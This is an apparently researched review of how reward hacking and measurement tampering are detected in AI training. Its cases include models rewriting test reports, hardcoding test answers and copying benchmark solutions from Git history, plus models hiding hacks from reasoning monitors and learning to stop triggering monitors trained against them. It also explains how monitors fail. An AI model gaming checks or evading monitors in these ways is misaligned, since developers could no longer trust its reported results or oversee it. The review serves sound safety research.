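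Ustaomeroglu and Qu's preparation was not entirely blind to the later model. They had read some of its responses before they designed the instructions for writing examples, and its outputs influenced their choice of alarm threshold. The test also covers only one fairly small update to one model.

An experiment with steering shows the drawback of having to anticipate the hack. As the later model wrote its answers, Ustaomeroglu and Qu adjusted its activations to lower its scores on the monitor. The number of answers that exploited the test software fell from 24 in 64 to zero. But some answers still hardcoded expected test results, a kind of cheating that the training examples had not covered.

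They also trained an unsupervised version, which learned only to predict the next set of numbers, and then grouped the later model's tokens by similarity. The groups associated with hacking contained 93.3 per cent of all hacking tokens. Of the labelled tokens in those groups, 72.0 per cent were hacking tokens, compared with about 8 per cent overall. Hacked responses tended to move towards these groups before the first passage the judge marked as hacking.

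That is encouraging, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this version as a monitor. They used labels to decide which groups were associated with hacking. About half of the examples in the version's training text depicted exploits, and about half of the responses used to form the groups were hacks. A developer looking for an unknown and rare hack would have neither labels for it nor such a high share of hacks in the data.

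### Monitors that go out of date

The same activation can mean something different after further training, so an accurate monitor may stop working when developers update the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this with linear probes, which classify text by taking a weighted sum of activations. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish requests a model should refuse from safe ones that resemble them. The study did not test probes for reward hacking.

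Duan trained the probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and kept the probes unchanged while updating the models in twelve ways. Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. The others fine-tuned it using small sets of additional weights. Duan made 2,520 comparisons of a probe's AUROC before and after an update.

| Type of update | Median change in AUROC | Comparisons with a drop of at least 0.05 | Comparisons that ended below 0.70 |
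|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (range over three types) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (range over three types) | −0.037 to −0.057 | 43% to 54% | 14% |

The risk also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57 per cent of comparisons, while probes for requests the model should refuse had one in only 8 per cent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw no obvious loss of accuracy with a similar kind of fine-tuning, but given Duan's results, a team should not assume its own monitor will be as durable.

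The updated activations usually still contained the information, since new probes that Duan trained on them typically recovered about 98 per cent of the lost performance. Duan also tested a repair that needed no labels. It gives the same prompts to the old and new models, fits a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 test cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them by Duan's standard, which was to recover at least half of the lost AUROC or bring the AUROC back above 0.70.

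An anomaly detector may be more vulnerable than a probe. A probe is affected only by changes along the direction it measures, but Mahalanobis distance responds to a shift in any direction, and most strongly in directions where the baseline varied little. In the example with two activations, suppose an update moves every honest item by one unit in x and minus one unit in y. The average honest item now has a D² of 20, above the alarm threshold of 9.2. The false positive rate rises from 1 per cent to about 94 per cent, even though the differences among honest items have not changed.

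InfoRM avoids this problem because the reward model does not change while the language model trains. A detector that uses the language model's own activations needs a new baseline or a repair after each substantial update. A new baseline could include hacks that the model has just learned. Duan's repair could have a similar flaw if it were used for anomaly detection. If the updated model has started hacking on the prompts used for the repair, the mapping could make its hacking activations look like those from the old model's honest work.

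## What if the model exploits the goal measure, or the monitor itself?

A baseline that includes a model's hacks weakens a monitor by accident, but the model can also undermine monitoring more directly. It may change what the goal measure reports, so nobody sees the evidence of failure. If the monitor's alarms affect training, the model may also learn behaviour that the monitor doesn't flag.

### Incomplete measures and tampered ones

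In CoastRunners, the boat earned every point by actually hitting a target, so the measure was accurate but incomplete. In measurement tampering, by contrast, the model changes the goal measure's reading without changing the outcome being measured. For example, an agent tampers if it edits a test report to show failures as passes. Osei's cleaning robot does something similar when it hides dirt under a rug, where its sensor can't detect it.

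The two need different remedies. A program that returns memorised answers to known test cases doesn't alter the tests, and each test correctly reports that the output matched. New test cases would expose the program, but not an agent that rewrites the report, since it could mark the new tests as passed too.

An incomplete measure still provides true information about what the agent did. For example, if a boat hits an implausible number of targets, the boat has behaved unusually. A tampered reading, however, may contain no information about the outcome.

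### What the readings alone cannot show

Suppose a monitor receives only the readings of the goal measure, m. However complicated its rule is, the rule comes down to a set A of readings that raise an alarm. Its error rates are:

True positive rate: t = Pr(m is in A | tampered)

False positive rate: f = Pr(m is in A | honest)

If tampered readings have the same distribution as honest ones, the true-positive rate t equals the false-positive rate f for every possible A, and more data or better statistics cannot change this. Precision is then bt / [bt + (1 − b)t] = b, the base rate, so a flagged run is no more likely to involve tampering than a run picked at random. The AUROC is 0.5.

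If the two distributions differ a little, the monitor can do a little better than chance. With P for the honest distribution and Q for the tampered one, the limit is:

t − f ≤ ½ Σ |P(m) − Q(m)|

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 coding runs, the agent has rewritten the test report in 100, and the monitor receives only "pass" or "fail". Honest runs pass 80 per cent of the time and tampered runs always pass, so the monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most 20 percentage points. Its best rule is to flag every pass, which catches all 100 tampered runs along with 720 honest ones. Precision is then 12.2 per cent, barely above the base rate of 10 per cent. Tampering raises the overall pass rate from 80 to 82 per cent, but a slight improvement in an honest model would produce the same rise. If the team looks only at runs that passed, all the readings are identical, so the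 monitor cannot distinguish tampered runs from honest ones.

An independent channel, meaning evidence that depends on the real outcome and that the agent cannot alter, can restore the signal. For code, the team could rerun each submitted program on a separate machine, with hidden tests that the agent can't reach. Suppose this second check fails 5 per cent of the honest programs that had passed and 95 per cent of those with a rewritten report. It flags 36 honest runs and 95 tampered ones, and precision rises from 12 to 73 per cent. For the cleaning robot, the channel could be the weight of the dirt in the bin.

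If the agent can alter the second measure as well, the readings match again and comparing them no longer reveals the gaming. Adding several more sensors of the same kind may therefore achieve little, because the agent may be able to alter those too.

### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets in which each item consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. When every measurement is positive, the item is a "real positive" if the outcome happened and a "fake positive" if it did not. Because the measurements are by design the same in both cases, the detector has to tell them apart from the text, which serves as the independent channel.

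In the simplest dataset, the text is a short Python program about a vault containing a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" each run some code, and the program then measures the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock. The protector's code has already replaced the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

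| Dataset | What the detector reads | Measurements | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Code that acts on the vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | Programs built from 29 templates that cannot cause tampering |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions, as predicted by GPT-4 | Simply written stories from a narrower range of prompts |
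| Text properties | A text with conditional instructions for rewriting it | Whether the rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Instructions without changes that imitate these three |
| Function correctness | A program, its description and its test cases | The result of each test | Functions of at most four lines, none of which passes a test while being wrong |

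The trusted set represents work that people understand well enough to rule out tampering, such as the behaviour of a model that has only imitated human demonstrations. The untrusted set represents what the model does after reinforcement learning, when nobody knows which of its successes are real. Detectors may train on both sets, including the measurements, but not on the true outcomes in the untrusted set.

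Roger and colleagues point out that this differs from ordinary anomaly detection because real positives in the untrusted set also lie outside the trusted distribution. A detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would flag them too. Fakes were also fairly common. In the vault's untrusted training data, they made up one in five of the items whose measurements were all positive.

Most of the detectors started from a language model trained to predict the measurements from the text. To predict that a robbed vault will still report a diamond, such a model probably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations, and the detectors tried to find it in different ways:

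- Tampering-evidence probing learns to recognise items whose measurements disagree, on the theory that a failed attempt at tampering fools some measurements and not others.
- Dirtiness probing learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes will look stranger than real successes. It is the closest of the methods to anomaly detection.
- Probing after concept erasure removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then learns from the trusted set what remains.

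On the vault programs, these three and a fourth method clearly beat the simple baselines. The paper describes them in its discussion as almost equal to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but one passage of the results contradicts this and says they did not come close. On the stories, tampering-evidence probing did best but was far from perfect, whereas a probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect. Training only on trusted stories made some detectors tend to rank fakes above real successes, with AUROCs well below 0.5.

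The other two datasets were harder. On text properties, tampering-evidence probing did notably better than simple baselines but much worse than the labelled probe. On function correctness, the dataset closest to everyday programming, no method beat the simplest baselines. One likely reason is that the underlying models were poor at predicting the measurements. Their AUROC for predicting whether all tests would pass was 0.80, compared with 0.93 for the corresponding vault prediction. The wrong programs in this dataset also don't interfere with the tests. They only fail on cases the tests don't cover, which is closer to gaming an incomplete measure than to tampering.

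Using several measurements helps because tampering has to falsify all of them. If an attempt falsifies each of three independent measurements with probability 0.9, the results are mixed about 27 per cent of the time, so a detector has many failed attempts to learn from. At a success rate of 0.99, mixed results fall to 3 per cent. The method therefore works best against unreliable tampering, and the most capable models may produce the fewest failed attempts for a detector to learn from.

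Roger and colleagues wrote or generated all of their cases of tampering, and nothing in the data was optimised to escape a detector. Later experiments have used models that learned to tamper by themselves. The models in *Countdown-Code* rewrote their own test file, and the three exploits in the environment used by Ustaomeroglu and Qu all interfere with the test software or its report. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their monitor on examples of those same exploits, while Roger and colleagues set the harder task of detecting tampering without any labelled examples.

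### When a jump in reward gives tampering away

The most direct way to apply anomaly detection to the goal measure is to look for unusual rewards. Shihab and colleagues did this to detect what they call reward tampering. Their detector summarises each episode's rewards in ten numbers, including the mean, variance, trend and number of sudden changes larger than three standard deviations. It then scores the episode with an isolation forest, an unsupervised method that splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each item from the rest.

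If 99 episodes earned between 0 and 10 points and one earned 1,000, a random cut between 0 and 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance of landing above 10 and isolating the 1,000-point episode. An episode that earned 9.8 points by tampering would take many more cuts to isolate, because legitimate episodes scored just above and below it.

A jump therefore reveals tampering when it takes the reward outside the range of honest work, or when honest progress is slow and smooth enough that an abrupt rise must have another cause. A jump does not help if honest work also reaches the maximum reward. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's coding environment, a response earns up to one point for its format and four for passing the tests, so a correct program and a patched test report can both earn five. A jump is also ambiguous when honest learning is abrupt, as it might be when an agent discovers how to open a door.

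Tampering that spreads slowly may produce no sudden change. Shihab and colleagues found that hacking emerged gradually in 67 per cent of cases, suddenly in 24 per cent and intermittently in 9 per cent, so a detector tuned to sudden changes would suit only about a quarter of the hacking they observed. These figures cover all kinds of hacking, and tampering alone could follow a different pattern.

Their tampering detector had the lowest AUROC of the six they built, each for a different category of hacking.

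| Category of hacking | What the detector used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Ratio of proxy reward to true reward | 0.847 |
| Wireheading (a model modifying its own reward process) | Integrity checks on the reward code | 0.834 |
| Proxy optimisation | Correlation between proxy and true reward | 0.821 |
| Objective misalignment | Sequences of actions | 0.798 |
| Exploitation patterns | Unusually high or low scores | 0.785 |
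| Reward tampering | Ten statistics of the reward | 0.763 |

The detectors with the true reward or direct access to the reward code did best, and those limited to scores and rewards did worst. This is consistent with the information limit, although some categories may also be harder to detect. Few developers could use the best detector in the table, since a team that could measure the true reward throughout training would probably train on it.

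The tampering detector's precision of 72 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3 per cent, or about 459. The three most common categories account for 89.7 per cent of those, which leaves about 47 episodes for tampering and two other categories. Even if all 47 were tampering, the detector would have caught about 35 at its true positive rate of 75 per cent. For precision to be 72 per cent, there could be only about 14 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.7 per cent. But Shihab and colleagues set the threshold so that about 10 per cent of training episodes would exceed it. At that rate there would be about 210 false alarms, and precision would be about 14 per cent. Perhaps the categories overlapped, or the detector's test used a different mix of episodes.

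### Stress-testing the evaluator

In January 2026 Shihab and colleagues revised the paper and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. An evaluator stress test makes a controlled change to a piece of work and compares the scores before and after. If the change should not affect quality but the score moves a lot, the score depends on something other than quality.

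Suppose a language-model judge gives two answers 9 out of 10. The team removes the headings and bold type from both without changing the content. One answer still scores 9 and the other drops to 6, so a third of the second answer's score came from its formatting. The team could not have learned this from the original scores. The test gets around the information limit by producing new scores under conditions the team controls.

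Harmless changes would not expose a patched test report, because the report would show a pass before and after. A team could instead deliberately break the submitted program. If the tests still pass, the result no longer depends on whether the program works.

Stress tests are experiments, so they suit work that a team can easily rerun, such as code or written answers. They are less useful for an agent's one-off actions in the outside world. Someone also has to decide which changes should matter, which brings back the semantic gap. For example, a new layout is irrelevant to a mathematical proof but may be the whole point of a slide presentation.

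### When alarms affect training

Sommer and Paxson could rank evasion below other problems because most attackers were not trying to evade the detector. That reasoning can fail for a model in training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns more reward, so once alarms reduce reward, it strengthens behaviour that avoids them, even if the model has no intention to deceive and no knowledge of the monitor.

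The strength of this pressure depends on what the developers do with the alarms. If they only read them, the model gets no feedback, though some pressure remains if they keep adjusting the training until the alarms stop. They can also act on the alarms directly, either by removing flagged responses from the training data (screening) or by lowering the reward for those responses (a penalty). With either method, only the hacks that the monitor misses earn full reward.

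The size of a penalty matters. Let R be the extra reward for passing the tests, P the penalty for a flagged response, and t and f the monitor's true and false positive rates. On a problem that the model can't solve, a successful hack earns R − tP on average, while an honest failure earns −fP. Hacking stops paying when:

P > R / (t − f)

When t and f are equal, as they are under the information limit, no penalty is large enough.

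Researchers tested monitor-based penalties and screening on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by training it on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that checked its answers. Without a monitor, it learned to hack on about 79 per cent of problems. With error-free labels, penalties kept the rate at about zero and screening kept it at 0.9 per cent. Weaker monitors were less reliable. Across all the monitors tested, hacking rose sharply in four of the screening runs and one of the penalty runs.

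In that failed penalty run, passing the tests was worth 3 points, the penalty was also 3 points, and the monitor caught 90 per cent of the hacks. A hack therefore still earned 0.3 points more on average than an honest failure. To make hacks score lower than honest failures, the penalty would have had to exceed 3.33 points even with no false alarms, and 3.75 points if the monitor also wrongly flagged 10 per cent of honest failures.

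Larger penalties also make each false alarm punish honest work more heavily. At the same monitor accuracy, penalties hurt the model's programming slightly more than screening did. In the runs where hacking took hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. The model may have learned to produce responses that its monitor handled badly, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

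### Two ways to penalise the same alarm

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared two kinds of penalty by repeating the training in which their coding model had learned to hack. They prepared each monitor beforehand, kept it fixed, and trained the model for 720 steps, twice as many as in the original run.

Reward shaping uses the monitor's scores to change the reward. Each token that scores above 0.5 loses four points, and a response with at least 20 tokens above 0.7 gets no credit for passing the tests. The model learns which responses earn more only through trial and error.

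With a direct penalty, the monitor's score becomes part of the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × average penalty on flagged tokens

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training computes how each trainable weight affects the monitor's score and adjusts the weights to lower it. The score can fall because the model stops hacking or because it represents the same hack with slightly different activations.

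The table shows results over three runs of each kind. For the last column, Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran the 553 labelled responses from their earlier test, about half of them hacks, through the trained models.

| Use of the monitor | Monitor | Hacking by step 720 | Alarms on known hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Their own | Near zero in all three runs | Nearly all flagged |
| Reward shaping | Linear probe | Near zero in all three runs | Nearly all flagged |
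| Direct penalty | Their own | Suppression failed in all three runs | None |
| Direct penalty | Their own, with a different scoring layer | Near zero in two runs, failed in one | None |
| Direct penalty | Linear probe | Suppression failed in all three runs | None |
| Direct penalty | Difference of means | Suppression failed in all three runs | None |

Models trained with reward shaping also solved more unseen problems without hacking than models trained with no monitor. The exception was shaping with the difference-of-means monitor, which flagged so much ordinary text that the reward fell to zero. That run stopped at step 90.

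The direct penalty with Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own monitor worked for roughly the first 300 steps, so it would have looked successful in a shorter experiment. By step 720, monitors that the models had been directly trained against had stopped raising alarms, both in the runs where hacking had returned and in the two where it had stayed near zero. A developer who relied on the alarms could not have told these runs apart. Ustaomeroglu and Qu distinguished them using separate rules that checked the final answers for known exploits.

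The monitors that stopped raising alarms may still have been able to distinguish hacking tokens from ordinary ones. In the runs with a direct penalty from the main version of the monitor, the token-level AUROC was still 0.992 to 0.993. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas an alarm requires a score above a threshold. For example, if the scores of hacking tokens fell from 0.9 to 0.4 and those of ordinary tokens fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the order would be unchanged but no score would exceed a threshold of 0.7. A lower threshold might therefore make the monitor work again, but setting one would require new examples of hacking, and nobody has tested whether the monitor could then keep guiding training.

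These results favour reward shaping, but they cover only 720 steps, one model and one set of known exploits. The rules that counted hacks could also miss a new kind of cheating. A model that visibly hacks less may still recognise opportunities to cheat. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes tests in which a model is given a task and a solution, then must say whether a limited evaluator would accept the solution and how it could pass despite being wrong. Models tuned on human feedback showed more of this understanding, even where the tuning had partly suppressed open hacking. The same understanding is useful for honest code review, so a model that has it is not necessarily misbehaving.

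All of these monitors were supervised. A penalty based on an unsupervised drift score would instead push the model towards behaviour that resembles the baseline, as the common KL penalty already does. Such a penalty could gradually make a drift monitor less useful, because the hacks that survived training would tend to be the ones it could not detect.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives results from a small training run that accidentally put pressure on a monitor. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, which many monitors read. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

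During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks left unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a 10 per cent improvement, even though the total rose by 26 per cent.

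In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout training. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The effect may differ in size in other companies' models, since Cheng observes that Gemini models generally have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's do.

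The lost evidence would be hard to replace. The detectors that Bercovich, Belenky and their colleagues tested on command-line agents caught far fewer hacks when they had only the agents' actions. A developer can protect some evidence by keeping at least one monitor out of the reward and using it only to check the others, but training may still weaken that monitor. In preliminary experiments, training a model against a language-model monitor sometimes reduced the accuracy of a deception probe that was not used in training, and training against the probe sometimes weakened the language-model monitor. The held-out monitor therefore needs regular checks against cases labelled by other means.

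## What can unsupervised comparison find that other monitors miss?

Besides serving as alarms, unsupervised methods can help people discover kinds of hack that nobody has described yet. An alarm has to classify every item, and keep doing so as the model changes, but a method used for discovery only has to show one clear example to someone who recognises it as a hack. Missing the other examples does little harm, and any harmless items it flags only take time to read.

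The best evidence for this use comes from Hodoscope, the tool that Zhong and colleagues built to compare groups of AI agents.

### How Hodoscope ranks actions

Once a user has sorted the recordings of agents into groups, Hodoscope works in five steps.

1. Split each recording into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why it probably did it. The summary leaves out file names and other project details, so reading a file produces almost the same text in any project.
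2. Turn each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers (an embedding), so that similar summaries have similar numbers.
3. Place the actions on a flat map with t-SNE, an algorithm that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill every part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
5. Rank the actions for a person to read.

The fourth step uses this formula, where f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every group h other than g:

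Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p)

The map shows regions with a positive difference in red, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

The ranking scores each action by multiplying a weight between 0 and 1, which rises with the density difference, by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. For example, an action with a weight of 1 that lies 0.2 units from the nearest listed action scores 0.2. An action with a weight of 0.3 that lies 2 units away scores 0.6, so it comes next. The reviewer therefore reads examples of several distinctive habits instead of twenty copies of one.

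### Clusters instead of outliers

Each action contributes an equal share of its group's total density. In a group of 4,000 actions, one bizarre action contributes 0.025 per cent, while 80 similar ones together contribute 2 per cent. The density difference is therefore large only where many of a group's actions lie close together.

Hodoscope subtracts densities, which gives different priorities from dividing them, as Steinwart and colleagues do. Suppose a lone odd action has a density of 0.001 in one group and 0.00001 in the others, while a habit has densities of 0.08 and 0.01. The lone action has the higher ratio (100 against 8), but the habit has a far larger difference (0.07 against about 0.001), so Hodoscope would show the reviewer the habit first.

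Comparing a model's behaviour with that of other models works well for finding hacks the model uses repeatedly. In one of the datasets, 17.3 per cent of a model's actions exploited the same loophole. A detector that learned normal behaviour from that model's own recordings would probably treat the exploit as routine, but the exploit stands out in a comparison with models that seldom use it.

### A new flaw and two known ones

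Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on three collections totaling more than 63,000 actions. The most important result came from Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real software project and asks an agent to write it again. The benchmark's designers had left the project's edit history in place, so an agent could use the version-control program Git to list earlier versions, find the missing code and copy it back.

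Nobody had reported this flaw before the team compared 15 models. The map for MiniMax-M2.5 showed a distinctive cluster of Git commands, and reading a few of them revealed the copying. OpenHands, the organisation that ran the evaluations, then began downloading each project without its history and retested the models (Neubig, 2026, *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*).

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
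|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence is strongest for MiniMax-M2.5, because its recordings show the copying and its running time nearly quadrupled once it had to write the code. The other four results are less certain. All the scores are close to multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 projects. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five projects and each of the others lost two, which could partly be ordinary variation between runs. DeepSeek's model also became faster after the repair, whereas losing a shortcut would probably have slowed it down.

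The other two collections contained known hacks. In one, GPT-5 worked on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and on the unsolvable versions from ImpossibleBench, where it often cheated. The comparison showed separate clusters for editing tests, adding code for special cases, and storing hidden variables to satisfy the tests. The trial was not entirely blind, because two of Hodoscope's three developers had also helped create ImpossibleBench.

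The remaining collection came from SWE-bench. The first evaluation of iQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, used outdated test environments in which the project's edit history still contained the official fixes. Hodoscope compared the model's actions with those of four other models. Only 79 of iQuest-Coder-V1's 4,006 actions, or 2 per cent, listed the project's edit history, but they formed a visible cluster.

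Each investigation took the team less than ten minutes of review and required opening no more than 12 actions. A language model also has to summarise every action to prepare the map, which cost about $35 for the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench collection.

### How much reading it saves

To measure how much reading this saves a reviewer, Zhong and colleagues used simple rules to mark obvious hacks, then counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first marked hack. They repeated this ten times, using a random half of the actions each time.

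Someone who reads in random order will also find a hack eventually. If m of N actions are hacks, the average position of the first one is:

(N + 1) / (m + 1)

For the unsolvable tasks, where the rules marked 297 of 26,375 actions as hacks, this gives 26,376/298, or about 89. The measured average was 91.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
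| Densest regions first, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Widely spread actions, ignoring density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with older, weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Outliers according to HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| *Share of actions marked as hacks* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

Hodoscope reduced the number of actions a reviewer had to read by a factor of about 6 on Commit0, 10 on SWE-bench and 23 on ImpossibleBench, compared with reading actions at random.

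HDBSCAN is the method in the table closest to conventional anomaly detection. The team used this clustering algorithm to model the other groups' usual behavior, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted. They used the marked hacks to choose its main setting for each collection, which a real user could not do. It still did worse than Hodoscope on all three collections, and worse than random on SWE-bench. The method can detect actions unlike those of the other groups, but it can't distinguish a single odd action from a repeated behavior. Another method, which spread the reviewer's attention widely and ignored density, did worse than random on all three collections.

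On Commit0 and SWE-bench, reading the densest regions first worked almost as well as comparing groups. The comparison made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the hacks were rarest, and results without it varied greatly between repetitions.

The test also assumes that a reviewer recognises a hack on sight. Its rule for SWE-bench counted as a hack any command that listed or displayed the edit history, though programmers often use such commands honestly. The tool's developers did the case studies themselves, and nobody has compared reviewers who use Hodoscope with reviewers who don't.

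The ranking would make a poor alarm. Among the first 20 actions, the rules marked an average of 5.6 as hacks on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench, so precision was between 6 and 28 per cent. These figures somewhat understate the ranking's performance, because the rules missed subtler hacks and the ranking is designed to move on to new kinds of behaviour. Even 6 per cent precision is acceptable when the whole list has 20 items and one discovery can lead to a fix that removes the loophole for every model.

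### Why a judge called it routine

When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of iQuest-Coder-V1's history commands, Claude judged the command to be routine until they described the exploit. This is weaker evidence against judges than it appears, because Claude saw only the command and not the copying that followed. Many programmers would also consider the command routine on its own. The description then gave Claude the missing context, but it also told Claude that the behavior was an exploit. The example does show that comparing models can reveal when one uses a routine command much more often than others.

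Judges with more context can also make mistakes. In their announcement of the tool, *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026), Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan report that judges were surprisingly easy to persuade, and often accepted an agent's sophisticated justification for a hack. They suggest this may be because agents and judges have similar training.

### Judges and hacks that nobody described

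But unlike the network detectors of 2010, judges can read a file's content as well as its size and destination, compare it with the user's instructions, and explain an alarm in plain language. The operators Sommer and Paxson described had to work out for themselves what an anomaly meant. A judge's report that "the agent copied the expected answers into its program" already includes much of that interpretation.

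Several 2026 studies tested how far this extends to unfamiliar hacks. Deshpande and colleagues did not give their judges the list of 54 kinds of hack in the data, and the judges' scores were modest even when they could compare sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it judged sessions one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks. Judges often excused a hack because the user had accepted the result or because the agent was open about its shortcut. A second judge might not help much, since the three best judges agreed with one another on 90.9 per cent of cases.

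*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) provides a more direct test. An agent had to check a set of orders against delivery records, and its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. The judges' prompts mentioned both tricks.

None of the prompts mentioned a third trick, padding the list of orders. An agent that has finished two of its four orders scores 2/4, or 0.50. If it adds two irrelevant orders and completes those, its score rises to 4/6, or 0.67, with no progress on the task. Kezendirane scripted 25 such episodes, along with 25 honest failures that left the same number of orders unfinished.

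The next table includes a simple program that checked for the two known tricks. All three monitors had the full record of the agent's actions.

| Monitor | Known tricks caught | Honest failures flagged | Padding flagged | Honest look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11 of 14 | 3 of 35 | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 14 | 10 of 35 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
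| Program with two rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Gemini's instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, which covers padding. Gemini mentioned the work on extra orders in all 25 of its explanations but never classed it as manipulation. It apparently did not work out how the extra orders affected the score.

Llama flagged every padded episode, but its explanation was always that the agent had removed required orders, when the agent had actually added irrelevant ones. A reviewer who checked that explanation might well dismiss a correct alarm. When Llama also received a structured list of changes, it still flagged every padded episode, but it wrongly flagged 15 of the 25 honest look-alikes as well.

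These results cover one artificial task and one scripted way of padding. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small model and ran with minimal reasoning, so a stronger judge might make the connection. Nobody has run Hodoscope on these episodes. It might well flag agents that keep adding orders to their lists if a comparison group rarely did so, and a person could then work out why.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) combines clustering with a judge. Its tool, Meerkat, groups similar recordings and passes the groups to an AI agent, which decides which recordings to examine closely and can compare them. The agent needs a written description of what counts as a violation, but the description can be broad.

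On ImpossibleBench, Meerkat did slightly but consistently better than a judge that read each recording separately. An agent that searched the same recordings without the clusters often failed on large collections. On CyBench, a benchmark of cybersecurity challenges, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 per cent, about four times the rate in earlier audits.

Meerkat also found that the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents, included an instruction file that gave the agent correct answers. The entry's developers, not the model, had cheated. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry that used the same model, the score fell from 81.8 to 71.7 per cent and the entry dropped to 14th place. They confirmed the incidents by hand, but nobody knows how many others Meerkat missed.

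### From a discovery to a narrow detector

Once people understand a new hack, they can describe it in other monitors' instructions. Zhong and colleagues chose six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters on ImpossibleBench and added them to the instructions of four judges. The judges already had instructions to look for cheating and never to accept edited tests.

| Judge | AUROC, original | AUROC, with examples | True positive rate at 5% false positives, original | The same, with examples |
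|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges, although GPT-4o-mini still caught nothing at a low false positive rate. The strongest judge did worse with them, losing about a third of its detections at that rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples made it focus on particular patterns and rely less on its own reasoning, even though the instructions described them as "non-exhaustive". They tried only one set of examples, so a different set might have reduced its performance less.

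A team with a strong judge might do better to leave the judge's instructions alone and write a separate check for the new hack. Kezendirane found that Gemini and the two-rule program together caught all 14 uses of the known tricks and flagged only one of 35 honest failures. But the pair still missed padding, because nobody had written a rule for it.

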